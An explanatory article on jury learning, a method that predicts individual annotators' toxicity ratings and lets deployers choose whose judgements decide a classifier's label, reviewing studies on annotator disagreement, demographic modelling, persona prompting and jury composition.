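# Jury learning: choosing whose judgements decide a machine learning label

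## When majority-vote labels lose dissent

Jury learning is a method for building a machine learning classifier in which someone must choose whose opinions the classifier follows. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and developed it for one task, detecting toxic comments online. It is part of wider research on what to do when the people who label training data disagree.

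A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. For a toxicity filter, the examples are comments labelled "toxic" or "not toxic". A company or research team pays several annotators (people who label items in a dataset) to judge each comment, then takes a majority vote, giving the comment the label most of them chose. The team discards the individual judgements and trains a model on the majority labels. The resulting aggregated classifier gives one answer per comment and has no information about who labelled what. Engineers usually test it against majority labels too.

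Gordon and colleagues proposed keeping the individual answers. Their model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would label a new comment. Whoever deploys the classifier then chooses the jury's composition by allocating seats to individuals or groups, such as six women and six men. The system draws annotators to fill the seats, predicts each juror's label, and computes a verdict from the predictions. A different composition can give a different verdict on the same comment.

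On some tasks, people have reasons for disagreeing and would disagree again if asked later. A majority vote keeps the largest group's answer and drops the others. Skipping the vote doesn't solve this if the model still gives only one answer per comment.

A model can still lose dissent when it trains on every annotator's label. Suppose four annotators call a comment toxic and six do not, and the team trains on all ten labels, with toxic as 1 and not toxic as 0. The model gets the same text ten times with conflicting labels and no record of who gave each one. Training pushes its prediction towards the value with the smallest total error, which under squared error is the average, 0.4. With a cut-off at 0.5, the comment is labelled "not toxic", as it would be by majority vote. Some researchers leave out the cut-off and have the model report 40%. This represents the disagreement more accurately,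 but a moderator who must keep or delete the comment learns only how many people object, not who they are.

### Two small calculations

Take a pool of ten annotators, seven from group X and three from group Y. One X member and all three Y members call a comment toxic. That makes 4 votes out of 10, so the label is "not toxic". Now seat a jury of six X and six Y from a larger pool in which both groups vote at the same rates. The X seats give 6 × 1/7, or about 0.86 toxic votes on average, the Y seats give 6, and 6.86 out of 12 is 57%. Nobody has changed their mind. (The 57% is an average: on about 40% of draws all six X jurors vote "not toxic" and the jury ties.)

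The original ten annotators were also a jury, with seven X seats and three Y seats that nobody chose on purpose. This example doesn't show that six of each is the right split. Every classifier trained on aggregated labels has an implicit jury, which is the mix of annotators its dataset happens to contain. In the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, that jury is 74% White.

Everyone else makes up the other 26%, and a comment usually gets only a handful of ratings. In a panel of five annotators drawn at random from a large pool, a group with a 26% share has a majority about 11% of the time and no members about 22% of the time. Adding more annotators per comment makes a majority for the group even rarer, because a larger panel resembles the pool more closely.

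### How much people disagree about toxicity

The dataset comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 17,280 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each comment got five ratings on a scale from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). All five annotators gave the same rating on only 15% of comments.

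The 85% figure overstates disagreement for two reasons. First, it counts a 1 against a 2 as disagreement. When Gordon and colleagues collapsed the scale into toxic (1 or more) and not toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. Second, Kumar and colleagues deliberately favored comments likely to divide annotators. In a pilot with 800 comments, they found the least agreement on those given middling-to-high scores, between 0.5 and 0.8, by Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. They then drew half of the final dataset from that range, so people would disagree less about the comments in an ordinary feed.

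The argument against majority vote depends more on who disagreed. Annotators' ratings varied with their identities and experiences in a way that random mistakes would not. Holding other traits constant, the odds that an annotator rated a comment at least "moderately toxic" were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important. These are odds, not probabilities, so if other annotators flag 20% of comments, odds 1.64 times as high mean about 29%.

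Gender, though, made no significant difference, and belonging to a racial or ethnic minority raised the odds by a factor of only 1.13. On this evidence, balancing a jury by gender alone would change few verdicts on random comments. It could still matter for comments about women, because an average over random comments can hide a difference between women's and men's judgements on one subject.

The same survey shows how badly a single answer fits a divided public. Only half of Kumar and colleagues' annotators agreed with Perspective on comments it scored as 90% likely to be toxic. When the researchers adjusted Perspective's cut-off for each person to fit their ratings, accuracy rose by 86% on average. Because this gain came from changing only one number per person, it suggests that much of the variation comes from some people being consistently stricter than others.

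### What the disagreement does to a classifier's score

A classifier can score well even when many people reject its answers. The usual score for toxicity classifiers is ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On a public Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, the best published classifier reached 0.95, measured against aggregated labels.

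In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested how that score changes if every annotator's own opinion counts as a right answer. To separate opinions from slips, they first defined a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. They then estimated how often a label departs from it, using 100,696 labels in the Jigsaw data from annotators who saw the same comment more than once. If each label departs from the primary one with probability p, two labels from the same person differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). On comments that split about six to four, r was 0.291, so p is about 0.18. The researchers subtracted that share from both sides of the split, which shrinks the smaller side proportionally more, and drew a new test set from what remained.

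The score fell to 0.73 for an imaginary oracle that always knows the majority's answer. No classifier that gives one answer per comment can score higher. A real classifier, built on a popular design from a public competition, dropped from 0.973 to 0.726, so better engineering of the same kind could raise its score very little.

The oracle scored 0.697 with no correction for slips and 0.734 with the correction, so slips account for about 0.04 of a shortfall of 0.30. That is probably an underestimate. When the researchers checked their method on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, it moved the ROC AUC only about a third of the way towards the value they got from those people's most frequent answers. A second way of estimating p, which needs no repeated labels, put the ceiling at 0.81, still well below 0.95.

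The correction lowers accuracy much less on older machine learning tasks, the kind on which majority vote earned its good reputation. The oracle kept an accuracy of 99.7% at deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and 91.1% at naming the object in a small photograph.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined where annotators disagree in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts in which three annotators each chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". Annotators split on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 test posts with a split, 405 (42.6%) divided annotators only between hate speech and offensive. An even spread over the three possible pairs of labels would give a third at most, so disagreement is concentrated between these two labels, though not dramatically.

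They then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, on the same posts.

| What the model learned from | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, split posts | Mean confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Proportions of the three votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each annotator's own labels, with the outputs averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

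The bottom row bears most directly on jury learning. That model had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, but the researchers averaged the outputs into one answer, which again lets the majority outweigh dissenters. The accuracy columns are weaker evidence of harm than the confidence column, because HateXplain's answer key is the majority label. Accuracy on split posts therefore measures how well a model predicts the majority vote of three annotators, and a model that captured every dissenter's judgement perfectly could score badly. The confidence column shows that the model trained on majority labels was most confident on posts where its errors were most disputable. Muhumuza and colleagues did not test jury learning, because HateXplain records no demographic information about its annotators.

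### When the dissenter made a mistake

Some dissenting labels are mistakes and should be outvoted. Annotators get tired, misread sarcasm and click the wrong box, and a vote among three or five of them is an easy way to correct these errors.

HateXplain allows a partial check, because its annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Pairs who split between hate speech and offensive highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Apparently they read the same thing but disagreed about whether it was hate speech, which makes skimming a less likely explanation. Some splits could still be mistakes, and Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three annotators, a 2–1 split may just be one person misreading the post.

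Researchers can also ask annotators why they disagreed. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people answer a series of questions about what each Reddit comment implied and about whom. The annotators then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments and sorted them by cause. The causes differed greatly between questions. On whether the implied claim was positive, neutral or negative, they had disagreed on 45% of comments, and they attributed 21 percentage points of that to error alone. On what kind of claim it was (about someone's behaviour or inherent qualities, for example), they had disagreed on 62%. They attributed 11 points of that to error and 23 to compatible answers, where they had picked out different implications and accepted each other's as correct. They marked another 15 points as differences of interpretation and failed to resolve most of the rest.

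These numbers are small, come from people assessing their own work, and cover only comments in which all three annotators found a toxic implication. They therefore give no error rate for judging whether a comment is toxic. They do show that a raw count of disagreements includes mistakes and compatible answers as well as real dissent. A jury built from raw labels would treat all three as dissent.

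Error seems to explain less of the disagreement in the data that AI companies use to teach language models which answers people prefer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) relays a finding that over 30% of examples in two such datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases.

Some tools improve on a raw vote. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, trace them back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. But an annotator who consistently dissents out of conviction can look much like one who is bad at the job. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, call treating such dissent as error the "noisy sensor" fallacy. One remedy they favour is deliberation, in which annotators discuss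 their reasons before settling on a label. This can expose a misreading, which neither a vote nor a jury of predicted labels can do.

### When the task is to apply a rule

The more serious objection is that many classifiers should not be trained on annotators' opinions. A social media company, for example, has a content policy and wants a model that applies it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call labelling for such a model prescriptive, because annotators set their own views aside and apply one written standard. Descriptive labelling asks annotators what they think, as a survey would.

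The same researchers measured how much the difference affects agreement. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its members agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Another group was given detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its members agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78.

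Most of the disagreement on those posts went away once people had a proper rule. When there is a rule, a dissenting label means that the annotator misapplied it or that the rule is unclear, and a majority vote is a sensible way to correct the label. A jury would be inappropriate because it would collect opinions on a question the rule is meant to settle.

This narrows the range of cases where jury learning is useful, though by less than it first appears. The remaining group in the experiment got the same question about criteria with only a short definition of hate speech, and its members agreed no better than people who were giving personal opinions (72.5%, kappa 0.15). Labels collected with a one-line definition therefore probably reflect annotators' opinions, whatever the dataset's makers intended. Writing a full rule is also hard work. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked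 in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Whoever writes the rule also still chooses whose view counts, though a written rule has the advantage, as Röttger and colleagues point out, that other people can read it and object to it.

High agreement does not prove that a rule is good. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree because they all follow the same flawed instruction.

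### Telling the cases apart

The quickest way to tell whether disagreement reflects error or opinion is to check what the annotators were asked. If they had a detailed standard, the team should treat disagreement as a fault in the standard or its use, fix that fault, and then take a majority vote. If they had only a bare question or a one-line definition, the labels are probably opinions. A team that isn't sure can repeat the experiment above on a few hundred items to see whether detailed guidelines reduce the disagreement.

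When labels are opinions, the next step is to check whether they are stable by having annotators label some items more than once. If annotators contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is noise, and collecting more labels and taking a vote will help. Gordon and colleagues also recommend computing the oracle's score on a pilot sample of perhaps 1,000 examples before training a model. If that ceiling is low, it is a sign that no single answer will satisfy most people.

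Chew and colleagues separate disagreement that follows the person from disagreement with other causes. They write the error in a label as β + ρ + σ, where β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's stable leaning, and σ is momentary noise, such as the effect of fatigue. Clearer items or more context help when β is large, and more labels help when σ is large. Choosing jurors makes a difference only where ρ is large, because ρ is the part that changes when different people label the item. A second version of the model gives each annotator their own correct answer, and Chew and colleagues offer a test of which version fits a dataset better. They tried the test on a language inference task, where the goal is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but not on toxicity.

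Even a large ρ needs human review. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator without medical knowledge who keeps marking a true claim about vitamin D as false. That lean is as stable as a moral conviction, and no one can tell the two apart from the labels alone.

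## Predicting how each annotator would label a new item

Jury learning has to predict how each juror would label a new comment, because nobody has labelled it yet. Labels are scarce even for old comments. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used 16,221 of the annotators and 102,463 of the comments in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset, and those annotators had rated about 0.03% of the possible pairs of annotator and comment. If the predictions are wrong, choosing the jury carefully does little good.

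### The data

The dataset needs several labels per item, several items per annotator, and an identifier linking each label to the person who gave it. Choosing jurors by a trait also requires knowing that trait for every annotator. A team can collect this information in a short survey when people start labelling, but it has to decide early what to ask, because it can't later assign jury seats by a trait the survey left out.

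In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 papers on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note that few datasets that keep individual labels also describe the annotators, though more have appeared recently. Kumar and colleagues' dataset does both. Each annotator rated at least 20 comments and reported their gender, race, education, politics and age, whether they were a parent, and how important religion was to them. Twenty ratings provide little evidence about a person, and much of the model's design is meant to compensate for that.

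### Borrowing from film recommendation

A film service predicts how a viewer will rate a film from the viewer's past ratings and other people's ratings of the film. If people with similar tastes liked it, the viewer probably will too. Gordon and colleagues saw annotators as similar to viewers, in that their opinions partly follow the groups they belong to and are partly their own.

Nobody has rated the new comment, which recommender engineers call the cold-start problem. A film service has this problem with new releases, but a toxicity classifier has it with every item. The model therefore has to predict each annotator's label from the comment's text, using how that annotator rated similar comments.

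### Inside the model

The model represents its inputs as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that training adjusts until similar inputs have similar lists. Gordon and colleagues took the text embedding from BERTweet, a language model pre-trained on English tweets, after fine-tuning it on a large toxicity dataset from Jigsaw. A new comment has no ratings, and the text embedding compensates by placing it near similar older comments.

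The group embeddings represent an annotator's survey answers. Everyone who gives the same answer shares the same numbers, so the ratings of thousands of women shape the numbers for "female". This helps the model predict the labels of an annotator who has rated only 20 comments. Each person also has their own annotator embedding, which lets the model learn how they differ from others with the same traits. It has 32 numbers, which is more than the number of ratings most people gave, so it probably captures broad tendencies such as strictness better than detailed opinions.

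The model joins these embeddings into one long list and passes it to a Deep and Cross Network, a design for large recommender systems. The cross part multiplies features together. In its standard form, each layer computes

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (W xₗ + b) + xₗ

where x₀ is the joined list, xₗ is the output of the previous layer, W and b are weights that the layer learns, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The multiplication matters because people's traits affect some comments more than others. If the model could only add, a bonus for "religion is very important to this annotator" would raise that person's predicted rating on every comment. With a product, the bonus can apply only to comments about religion. Each layer allows one more factor, so three layers can combine up to four features, such as a topic with an annotator's gender, race and politics. The deep part is an ordinary three-layer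 neural network, which can learn patterns that don't reduce to a few products. The result is one predicted rating on the dataset's scale from 0 to 4.

Gordon and colleagues trained the whole model for two epochs (passes through the training data), then froze BERTweet and trained the remaining parts for eight more. Language models like BERTweet start to memorise their training examples after a few epochs, but the annotator embeddings, group embeddings and network start from random values and need more training.

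### Accuracy in the original tests

To test the model, Gordon and colleagues held out 5,000 comments with 24,545 ratings. They measured the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between a predicted rating and the one the annotator gave.

| Annotators | MAE, aggregated classifier | MAE, jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
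| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The aggregated classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, and jury learning improved predictions most for them. The gap in error between Black and Asian annotators shrank from 0.29 to 0.03. Jury learning also cut the error from 1.05 to 0.62 for juries that 16 online moderators had designed.

A version with group traits but no annotator identities had an error of 0.81. Adding traits therefore reduced the error by 0.09, and adding identities reduced it by another 0.20. Traits might not have reduced the error at all if identities had been added first, but the researchers did not test a version with identities alone.

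These figures measure how well the model predicts new ratings from annotators already in its training data. The held-out ratings came from more than 11,000 annotators, about two ratings each, so most of each person's ratings were probably used for training. The error is also unlikely to reach zero, because no model can predict when annotators will contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators do so about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

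A jury's verdict combines many predictions, so its error could be smaller than the error on one juror. Gordon and colleagues checked this on 550 comments, each rated by ten people, by comparing the average of the ten predictions with the average of the ten ratings. The MAE was 0.27, against 0.41 for the aggregated classifier. If the ten errors were independent, averaging would cut the single-juror MAE of 0.61 by a factor of √10, to about 0.19. The higher observed MAE suggests that some errors are shared, as when the model misreads a comment and gets most of the panel wrong in the same direction, and adding jurors won't remove those errors.

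The panel test used whoever had happened to rate each comment, rather than panels composed by group. It shows that knowing who is on a small panel helps predict the panel's average. Gordon and colleagues had no real juries of six women and six men to compare with, so they couldn't measure how closely the system would match such a jury's verdict.

### Whether group traits help

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, made a comparison close to the missing one. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 annotators from the same toxicity dataset. They started with a model that had a separate output layer for each annotator, then added a layer for each group, testing gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately. As a control, they shuffled annotators among the groups, which kept the extra layers but made the group labels meaningless.

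Annotators' real traits predicted their labels no better than shuffled traits did. The researchers scored predictions of "toxic" or "not toxic" with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms (higher is better). For women, F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. No difference was statistically significant for any trait. Orlikowski and colleagues pointed out that the 2022 tests of jury learning compared the full model with one that used only group information, so it is unclear whether traits improve that model's predictions once it has annotators' identities.

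They had tested one trait at a time, however. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that combinations of traits matter more. On the same toxicity dataset, they gave a model each annotator's full set of traits and reached an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with a separate output layer for each annotator and 0.486 for one trained on majority labels. They also argue that about 20 ratings per annotator are too few to train a separate layer, which is a fair criticism of the 2023 experiment.

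Their evidence is weaker than the headline gap suggests. When they switched to another text model, RoBERTa, the version trained on majority labels rose to 0.613 while the version with traits stayed at 0.645. They also did not test a shuffled control or a model with annotator embeddings like those in jury learning. A full set of traits can identify one person, so the model may have been using the traits to learn about individuals.

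Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3 on five other datasets, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment. For annotators the model had trained on, adding age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions somewhat. Adding an ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding both was no better than adding the number alone. The gains from traits came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test set. Traits gave no consistent benefit when many annotators shared a profile, and the gains from traits were negligible for annotators absent from training.

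This stronger evidence suggests that traits add little once a model has enough ratings from the person. Jury learning uses traits both to predict ratings and to choose jurors, so a practitioner still needs them for choosing jurors even if the model predicts each juror's ratings from that juror's past ratings. The finding is a bigger problem for methods that model "women" or "conservatives" as a group instead of modeling individuals.

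### Attempts to match the original accuracy

Other researchers have had mixed results with the recommender idea. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, tried neural collaborative filtering on the same toxicity dataset. This method learns an embedding for each annotator from past ratings, starting from random values as jury learning does. It reduced the mean absolute error only slightly, from 0.81 for their baseline to 0.79 or 0.80.

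A different design by Jaggi and colleagues did better. They described each annotator in text, combined the description with the comment, and passed both through an OpenAI text embedding model. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.75 with the comment alone, 0.71 with the annotator's traits added, and 0.66 with the annotator's past ratings added instead. With traits, past ratings and survey answers about online habits and attitudes, it fell to 0.61, the same as jury learning. Small differences between these figures are unreliable, since adding the survey answers to past ratings raised the error from 0.66 to 0.69.

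A newer text model with no information about annotators had an error of 0.75, lower than both Gordon and colleagues' aggregated classifier (0.90) and their version with traits (0.81). The test sets differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but some of the improvement in the 2022 paper may reflect a weak baseline. In Jaggi and colleagues' setup, information about the annotator reduced the error by 0.14, about half of the 0.29 reduction in the original test.

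In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) rebuilt jury learning and compared it with several other methods on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on toxicity, the task for which Gordon and colleagues had developed it.

Xu and colleagues' setup differed in important ways, including the use of ModernBERT instead of BERTweet for the text. On toxicity, only 40% of annotators overlapped between training and test, compared with 85% to 92% on the other datasets. Every unfamiliar annotator got the same default embedding, which contained no information about that person. If familiar annotators account for 40% of the ratings and have an error of 0.61, and the rest have the traits-only version's error of 0.81, the overall error is 0.73 even without other problems.

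Low overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the competing models that used annotator identities were tested on the same unfamiliar people. One of these, Xu and colleagues' own model, had the lowest error for every group on toxicity. It sends each prediction through specialised subnetworks chosen partly by the annotator's traits. The researchers had also given jury learning extra tuning on the toxicity dataset because it was performing badly.

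The results are closer in an appendix to the same paper, which compares the average prediction for each text with the average of its actual ratings. On toxicity, the paper's model performed about as well as the other leading methods. Averaging hides errors about individuals when they point in opposite directions, so this is a poor test of whether the model predicts a particular juror's ratings, though it is closer to what a verdict requires. It is reasonable to conclude that the 0.61 is achievable on this dataset but depends on the text model and on having ratings from the people in question.

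### Language models as substitute jurors

Collecting ratings from thousands of people is expensive, while a language model can generate ratings in minutes. In persona prompting, a researcher describes a person to the model, such as a Black woman in her forties with a college degree, and asks how that person would rate an item. Xu and colleagues tried this with four language models and compared them with a baseline that gives every item the dataset's average rating.

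| Task | MAE, always guessing the average | MAE, best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Politeness of emails | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Safety of chatbot replies | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Toxic comments | 1.05 | 0.93 |

The best model did worse than a constant guess on two of the five tasks. Safety ratings ran from 1 to 3 while the others covered five points, which makes errors on safety smaller. Xu and colleagues describe the match with human ratings as moderate and suggest using predicted labels to supplement human ones. Adding predicted labels to the training data helped on offensiveness and safety, but helped little on politeness and not at all on doctors' communication.

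Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 experiments also found that persona prompting was weak and that adding traits to the prompt gave no consistent benefit. The models in both studies are well behind the best ones of late 2026. A newer model may read a comment much better, but its only information about the annotator would still be the description in the prompt. Two people with the same traits get the same prompt, so any difference between their simulated ratings is due to chance. A jury of such personas therefore leaves out the disagreement within a group that jury learning tries to keep.

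A language model that labels comments without a persona still has an implicit jury, because its labels are closer to some groups' judgements than to others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' labels with those of annotators from different regions, ages and genders. In profiles built from three other datasets, the models' labels were consistently closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa.

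A model predicts a person's labels better when given their past ratings than when given a description of them. Jaggi and colleagues prompted Mistral, an open language model, and got a mean absolute error of 0.78 from the comment alone, 0.76 with the annotator's traits and 0.73 with their past ratings. Using past ratings still requires collecting them from each annotator.

### Checks before seating a jury

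A team building such a model should report its error separately for every group that might get a seat on the jury, as Gordon and colleagues recommend. The error may be unreliable for small groups. Zhang and Çöltekin, for example, had only 86 toxicity ratings from non-binary annotators in their test set. Their model seemed to predict these ratings better than those of men or women, but they warn that the comments may simply have been easy. If a group has that few ratings, the team should collect more before relying on the error measured for that group.

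The team should also train a version with annotator identities and no traits, and another with the traits shuffled. If both match the full model, traits should be used to select juries but left out of the predictor. A simpler baseline would add one number per annotator, representing how strict they are, to a text-only prediction. If a more complicated model can't beat this baseline, it captures little about the annotators beyond their strictness.

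Finally, the team should hold out all the ratings from some annotators. The model's error on these people estimates its error on a juror who has completed the survey but hasn't labeled anything. If that error is close to a text-only model's, the survey isn't enough to add someone to a jury, and new jurors should rate some comments first. To find out how many, the team can give the model 5, 10 and then 20 of each held-out person's ratings and see when the error stops falling.

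## Choosing a jury and checking its verdict

Once a model can predict every annotator's rating of a new comment, the deployer has to decide whose ratings count. Gordon and colleagues' interface shows twelve empty seats, the usual number on an American jury, and the deployer describes who should fill each one. A description can name one trait ("woman") or several ("Black LGBTQ+ woman"). The deployer can also pick annotators individually or change the number of seats.

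### From seats to a verdict

For each comment, the system then works through four steps:

1. It draws annotators at random to fill the seats, and repeats the draw until it has 100 juries that fit the description.
2. It predicts each juror's rating.
3. It averages the ratings within each jury.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

Here is the same calculation with three juries of three, where a comment counts as toxic at 1 ("slightly toxic") or above:

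| Predicted ratings | Average | Jury's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 | Toxic |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 | Toxic |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | Not toxic |

The median average is 1.0, so the verdict is "toxic", and two of the three juries agree with it.

A single jury's verdict would depend heavily on who was drawn. Mitchell Gordon told VentureBeat that about 40% of the labels in a popular toxicity dataset would flip if different random annotators relabelled it, because only a few people decide each label. Taking the median of many juries makes the result steadier. If predicted ratings vary among eligible jurors with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.29 for the average of one 12-person jury and about 0.04 for the median of 100 such averages.

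The median also limits the damage from a few bad predictions, though not from errors that most jurors share.

The system reports what share of the juries reached each decision. This measures how much the verdict depends on which jurors are drawn, not how much people agree. Suppose 60% of eligible annotators would vote "toxic". About 67% of 12-person juries would have a majority for "toxic", and so would 98% of 101-person juries, even though 40% of annotators disagree. A moderator should therefore also look at how votes split within the juries.

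### Averages and votes

The system averages jurors' ratings but takes a majority vote when they give yes-or-no labels. The two rules can give different verdicts. Ratings of 0, 0, 0 and 4 average 1.0, so the comment counts as toxic even though three of the four jurors saw nothing wrong with it. It would not count as toxic with ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75, even though three jurors found it slightly toxic.

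Averaging gives strong objections more weight. On this scale, a quarter of the jury can get a comment labelled toxic by rating it 4, even if everyone else rates it 0. Jurors who think a comment is harmless have no matching power to protect it. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that White annotators are more likely, on average, to label African American English as toxic. Suppose nine jurors misread a comment in that dialect and rate it 2, while three who speak the dialect rate it 0. The average is 1.5, and speakers of the dialect would need seven of the twelve seats to bring it below 1. A team that worries about wrongly removing comments should choose the threshold as carefully as it chooses the jurors.

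### Juries that change with the topic

The jury can also depend on the comment. In Gordon and colleagues' example, six seats stay fixed and a short piece of code assigns the other six. It gives them to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black annotators if it contains "#blm".

There is some evidence for drawing more jurors from the group a comment targets. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that people flag hate speech more readily when it is aimed at their own race, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite a similar finding for LGBTQ people. A fixed jury with a few members of each group would dilute those judgements on the comments where they differ most from other people's.

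Many misogynistic comments contain no hashtag, so hashtags are a crude way to detect a topic. Gordon and colleagues suggest using topic modelling instead, but a topic model's mistakes would put the wrong people on the jury. In their other example, a news-sharing site assigns four seats according to the section where someone posted the article, such as women's rights, so a person has already identified the topic. The deployer still needs a rule for comments that concern several groups.

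### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

A moderator may want to know how different a jury would have to be to decide the other way. Gordon and colleagues call the answer a counterfactual jury. Let pₖ be the number of seats that group k holds, sₖ the group's predicted rating, and n the total number of seats. The jury's average is

v = (Σ pₖsₖ) / n

For a comment judged not toxic, the system looks for a new allocation p\* that minimises

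Σ (pₖ − pₖ\*)²

while keeping n seats in total, giving no group a negative number, and bringing the average above 1.

Suppose the model predicts 1.3 for group A and 0.7 for group B. A jury of four As and eight Bs averages 0.9, so the comment is not toxic. Six of each averages exactly 1.0, which isn't above 1. Seven As and five Bs average 1.05, so the smallest change moves three seats. (The paper is inconsistent about the boundary. Its moderator study counts an average of exactly 1 as toxic, and under that rule six of each would be enough.)

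Gordon and colleagues describe this as a problem that convex optimisation can solve, but standard convex methods allow fractions of a seat. In the example, these methods would stop at a fraction just above six As, and rounding down to six would leave the verdict unchanged. Requiring whole seats makes this an integer problem, which is easy when there are few groups. A computer can try all 13 ways to split twelve seats between two groups, or all 1,820 ways to split them among five. The problem gets harder if the deployer treats thousands of annotators as separate options.

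Squaring the differences favours small changes spread across groups. Taking three seats from one group adds 9 to the total, while taking one seat from each of three groups adds 3.

A comment is a good candidate for human review if moving one jury seat from one group to another reverses the verdict. If every group's predicted rating is below 1, no reallocation of seats among those groups will change the verdict to toxic.

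### What moderators chose

To see how people would choose a jury, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators, most from Discord. In an online survey about a hypothetical platform, each moderator looked at sample comments and filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the implicit jury's share of non-White jurors, or about nine seats in twelve. They also had 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors, mainly because the dataset contains so few non-binary annotators. In the sample that Orlikowski and colleagues drew from it, 23 of 5,002 annotators were non-binary, and 31.5 times that share is less than two seats in twelve. The shares of liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly between the moderators' juries and the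 implicit jury.

Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. The form may have encouraged this because it offered seven options for race, and a moderator who spread the seats evenly across them would have chosen a jury that was 86% non-White. All 18 moderators were also under 35.

After the survey, the researchers ran the juries on their test comments. The aggregated classifier was less accurate for the jurors these moderators had chosen, with an error of 1.05, than across all annotators, where its error was 0.90. Jury learning cut the error on the chosen jurors' ratings to 0.62.

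Replacing the aggregated classifier with a moderator's jury flipped an average of 13.6% of decisions between toxic and not toxic (standard deviation 4.1 percentage points across moderators). Pairs of annotators disagreed about the flipped comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. In Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), Gordon called the changes "a lot of different decisions" and said the edge cases could matter greatly to a community.

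The study doesn't show that the new decisions were better. The moderators had finished the survey before the researchers computed the verdicts, so they had no chance to say which decisions they preferred.

### How much of the 14% comes from the jury

The figure would probably be lower on an ordinary feed, because the dataset overrepresents divisive comments and those flip more often.

A bigger problem is that the comparison changed the model and the jury at the same time. The two models give different predictions even for the same panel of annotators, so some comments near the threshold would get a different label whatever jury the moderators chose. A proper control would run the jury model with a jury that matches the dataset, including its 74% White share. Comparing that jury's verdicts with those of the moderators' juries would isolate the effect of the jury's composition. The paper's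 main text reports no such control.

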